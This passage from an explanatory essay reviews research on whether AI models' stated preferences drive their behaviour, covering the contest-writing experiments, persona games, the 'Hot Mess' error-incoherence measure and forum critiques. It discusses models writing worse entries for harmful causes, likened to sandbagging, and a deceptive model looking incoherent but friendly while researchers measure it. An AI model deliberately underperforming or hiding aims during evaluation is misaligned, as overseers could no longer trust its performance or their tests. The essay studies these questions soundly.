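The models wrote better when simply asked to, but not when doing so could bring about an outcome they preferred. They wrote no better for a chance to save 1,000 people than in a contest with nothing at stake. Their writing also did not improve when the differences in utility were larger or, for the essays, when the models could reason first.

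Zhou and Ackerman conclude that rankings of this kind don't reveal desires that motivate a model, and that undesirable preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. A model's ranking might not affect how it writes an essay but still affect how it allocates aid, because allocating aid consists of choosing between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

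A model may also have treated the sponsor as a fiction. This is less convincing as a complete explanation because models wrote worse for harmful causes, even though the sponsor was just as fictional. But mentioning something harmful could affect a model's writing whether or not it believed the offer.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences carry over from one game to another. The experiment gave models 24 personas that put different weights on their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflicted, such as one where players share a limited resource. They also took 15 standard tests that economists and psychologists use to measure such preferences.

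Abels and colleagues estimated both what a model valued and how it departed from the best choice, for example by planning only one step ahead or repeating its last move. This is the split between reward and planner that Armstrong and Mindermann described, so the estimates depend on which mistakes the researchers allowed for. The preferences they inferred from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games. But a formula fitted to one game had some success in predicting play in the others.

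Success across the games supports the predictive claim better than a good fit within one questionnaire, because the games involve different problems. But it mainly concerns assigned goals, because the personas specified what the models should care about. A model could pursue an assigned goal from one game to the next without having stable preferences of its own.

### What variable errors show

*Utility Engineering* measured whether a model's choices were consistent with each other. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether a model fails in the same way each time. For example, suppose two programs are meant to keep a room at 20°C. The first always sets it to 22°C, and the second sets it to 18°C half the time and 22°C the other half. Both are always off by 2 degrees, so their average squared error is 4. The first program's error is all *bias*, because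 its average setting is wrong, while the second's is all *variance*, because its average is right but its settings vary.

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Error-incoherence is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a similar formula based on answer probabilities. They tested mid-2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question.

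The researchers' clearest finding was that models' errors varied more on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied more. This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model incoherent, because on some questions longer arguments can make several answers look plausible, while a short argument may do so for only one.

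The results for model size were mixed. In one family of models, larger models' errors varied less than smaller models' on easy questions, but about as much or more on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent can't use this method for actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

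The researchers take this as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody intended. In their summary, they imagine an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down.

RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure describes only the make-up of a model's errors. A model that almost never fails could have an error-incoherence close to 1 if its few failures varied, and it could still competently pursue a goal its users would hate. A broken model that always gives the same answer, by contrast, counts as perfectly coherent. One commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so a perfect player could look incoherent. One of the researchers conceded in the comments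 that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

Variable errors mostly show that an agent is unreliable, and they aren't evidence against its having a goal. Suppose Ruth misses four classes in a year because of a late bus, a migraine, a funeral and a mixed-up date. These causes have nothing in common, as one would expect if she is trying to attend and sometimes can't. Consistent failures, however, can reveal a rival goal. If Ruth had missed all four classes because friends had invited her to the pub, an observer would have reason to suspect a competing motive.

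Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, told RobertM that a model secretly pursuing its own aim would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want, which would count as bias. If most of a model's error is variance, any unintended aims it has are at least unlikely to stay the same from one occasion to the next. However, RobertM pointed out to another reader that a deceptive model could look incoherent but friendly while researchers were measuring it. The measure can't rule this out, because it covers only the tasks on which researchers apply it and requires a known right answer.

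*From Drift to Hot Mess Failures*, another essay on LessWrong, accepts that the measure doesn't justify broad claims about goals, but points out that variable failures still matter in practice because they get worse as tasks get longer. An assistant that wanted exactly what Ruth wanted but forgot its task every few hours would still cause her problems.

### Why models write worse for a harmful cause

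Zhou and Ackerman's result about harmful causes is a good case for comparing goals with habits. They compared entries in a contest whose sponsor would fund something harmful with entries in a contest without a sponsor. Even after they removed outright refusals, the entries for harmful causes won only 40.5 percent of the time. The effect was strongest for grant summaries, which won 29.9 percent of the time, and too small to be sure of for incident reports. Zhou and Ackerman compare the effect to sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability.

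One explanation is that the model has a goal and writes a weak entry to keep money from the harmful cause. Another is that the model has a habit, learned in training, of writing more guardedly whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, and it loses the contest because its essay is guarded. Both explanations predict the result, but their predictions would differ if the researchers changed the rules.

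| Rules of the contest | Prediction if the model aims to prevent the harm | Prediction if harmful wording triggers weaker writing |
|---|---|---|
| The cause gets money if the entry wins | Worse writing | Worse writing |
| The cause gets money if the entry loses | Better writing | Worse writing |
| The cause gets money either way | No change | Worse writing |

The second row would be the most informative, because only a model that responded to consequences would write better in order to stop something harmful.

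The existing results are mixed. Models sometimes refused to write for a harmful cause and sometimes wrote badly. Withholding help in two different ways looks a little like pursuing a goal, as an animal does when it runs or digs depending on where the food is. But a single trained aversion to harmful text could produce both behaviors. Models also didn't write any better for outcomes they preferred, which counts against the goal-based reading, because an agent that adjusted its effort to the consequences would presumably try harder when 1,000 lives depended on its essay.

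However, the goal could be narrower than that. Many people would do a poor job for an arms dealer but wouldn't work late for a charity they like. Similarly, a model could care about not contributing to harm but be indifferent to doing good. It could also have many ordinary habits alongside that one goal, as we would expect of Carlsmith's messy agents.

A developer who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know whether it is a habit or a goal. If it is a habit, training the model to write good essays for every sponsor should largely remove it. If it is a goal, the model may write good essays but find another way to avoid helping, perhaps in a kind of task the developer did not think to test.
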